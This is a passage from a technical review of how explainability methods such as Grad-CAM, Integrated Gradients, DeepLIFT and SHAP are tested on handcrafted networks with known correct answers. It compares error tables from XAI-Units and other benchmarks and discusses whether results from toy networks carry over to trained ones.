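| Grad-CAM | positive pixels only, with a smoothed correct answer | passes |

The settings mattered as much as the method. Changing the reference from black to the true background colour, a difference of only 20 out of 255 brightness levels, turned a failure into a pass. The explainer was only partly responsible for the failure. Black is an unfamiliar colour to the network, so changing the background from black to grey does affect the output, and the background pixels do contribute relative to black. DeepSHAP also used a black reference, which may account for some of its wrong signs.

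### Unit tests for single behaviours

Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, borrow an idea from software engineering, where a unit test checks one small piece of a program. Each of their handcrafted networks shows a single behaviour, such as one feature cancelling another. Most use tables of numbers instead of images. These are the mean squared errors for four of the behaviours:

| Explainer | Weighted sum | Cancelling features | Feature that matters when it is 0 | Logical OR |
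|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | 0.000 | 0.175 | 11.899 | 3.287 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| LIME, without a penalty | 0.000 | 0.179 | 0.000 | 0.064 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.000 | 0.352 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.000 | 0.010 |

Every explainer in the table is exact when the model is a weighted sum. Multiplying the input by the gradient fails badly when a value of 0 is meaningful, because the product is then always 0. Kernel SHAP and Shapley value sampling estimate the same quantity, so Kernel SHAP's much larger errors probably come from its approximation. The correct values come from setting features to a reference value, so even exact Shapley values may have some error where features interact.

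The benchmark also exposed a fault in Captum's version of DeepLIFT. In one network, some features only shift all the logits equally, which doesn't change the probabilities, so these features should get no credit for them. Captum's default settings gave an average error of 62.9 on this network. When Lee and colleagues explained the logits instead and applied the normalisation step from the original DeepLIFT paper, the error fell to 0.

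The image tests in XAI-Units are harder to interpret because they use trained networks. The images show shapes or dinosaurs on textured backgrounds. When each object appeared equally often on every background, three gradient-based explainers put 94 to 96% of the attribution on the object for a convolutional network, but only 68 to 71% for a vision transformer. The transformer may have used the background more, or the explainers may work less well on transformers, and the test can't show which.

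### Checking the tests themselves

A known answer can also show whether other tests rank explainers correctly. Zhang and colleagues ranked eight explainers by F1 score and correlated this ranking with those from insertion, deletion and Sensitivity-n. The tests replaced pixels with black, which one version of the network treats as an unfamiliar colour:

| Network | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-n |
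|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbed by unfamiliar colours | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Not disturbed | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |

For the network disturbed by unfamiliar colours, the insertion ranking was unrelated to the correct one, and the deletion ranking matched it only moderately. This supports the concern that removal tests partly measure the network's reaction to the fill.

The paper's exact numbers are doubtful. Applying Spearman's formula to the ranks in its appendix gives −0.36, −0.19 and 0.02 for the first row, and 0.76, 0.67 and 0.43 for the second. In both the paper's numbers and these recalculated ones, all three tests do worse with the disturbed network. But the network may not account for the whole difference, because the rows also use different correct answers. The first counts only positive pixels, while the second counts all relevant ones.

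The correlations were 0.94 to 1.00 in a simpler setting with white pixels on a black background. Removed pixels were replaced with black, and the group had adapted the tests to count how often removing a pixel changed the output. By design, the output changes exactly when the removed pixel is white, so close agreement was almost guaranteed.

Domeniconi and colleagues graded metrics in the same way, using their shapes and ten explainers. Average Drop did worst. It dims each image according to its map, as Oh and Noh's test does, so a map that is 1 everywhere leaves the image unchanged and gets a perfect score. Their own metric, ARCC, did best. It combines the ROAD removal test with measures of how compact and how stable a map is. ARCC gives higher scores to maps that highlight a small area, and many of the shapes are small, so the dataset may favour it. On FunnyBirds, ARCC and ROAD did about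 equally well.

### Do results on toy models carry over?

The main objection to handcrafted networks is that explainers may behave differently on large trained ones. Zhang and colleagues did not test transformers, and they concede that their network doesn't fully resemble a trained one. Its circuits respond to one exact shade out of 16.7 million, whereas trained networks usually respond to similar colours in similar ways.

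XAI-Units provides some direct evidence for the objection. The error of Integrated Gradients was 0.175 on the handcrafted network with cancelling features, but 0.060 on a trained network. Lee and colleagues suspect that training spreads the cancellation over many neurons, so that fewer gradients vanish. The handcrafted network may therefore exaggerate the method's weakness. But Kernel SHAP's error rose from 0.470 to 0.574 on the trained network, so trained networks aren't always easier to explain.

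Zhang and colleagues reply that one failure is enough to refute a general claim. If a method is supposed to reach a faithfulness score of at least $\gamma$ on every network in a class $\mathcal{F}$, a single counterexample disproves it:

$$\exists f\in\mathcal{F}:\; M(\phi, f) < \gamma$$

Here $M$ is the score, such as F1. Passing the test proves much less than failing it, because the method could still fail on another network in the class. The argument from failure is sound, but it refutes only the claim that the method works on every network in the class, so a method that fails on a colour counter may still work on a particular ResNet.

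How much a test failure matters for a trained network depends on its cause. Grad-CAM averages gradients over the feature map in every network, so it could also attribute the output to the wrong dog in an ordinary photograph. A failure caused by circuits that respond to a single shade is less likely to recur in a trained network. If the cause is unclear, a tester can plant a trigger in a network of the same design as the one to be explained, as Yang and colleagues did with ResNets of up to 101 layers. They found that Grad-CAM, FullGrad and gradient saliency were sensitive to the choice of network, while most of the other explainers performed consistently.
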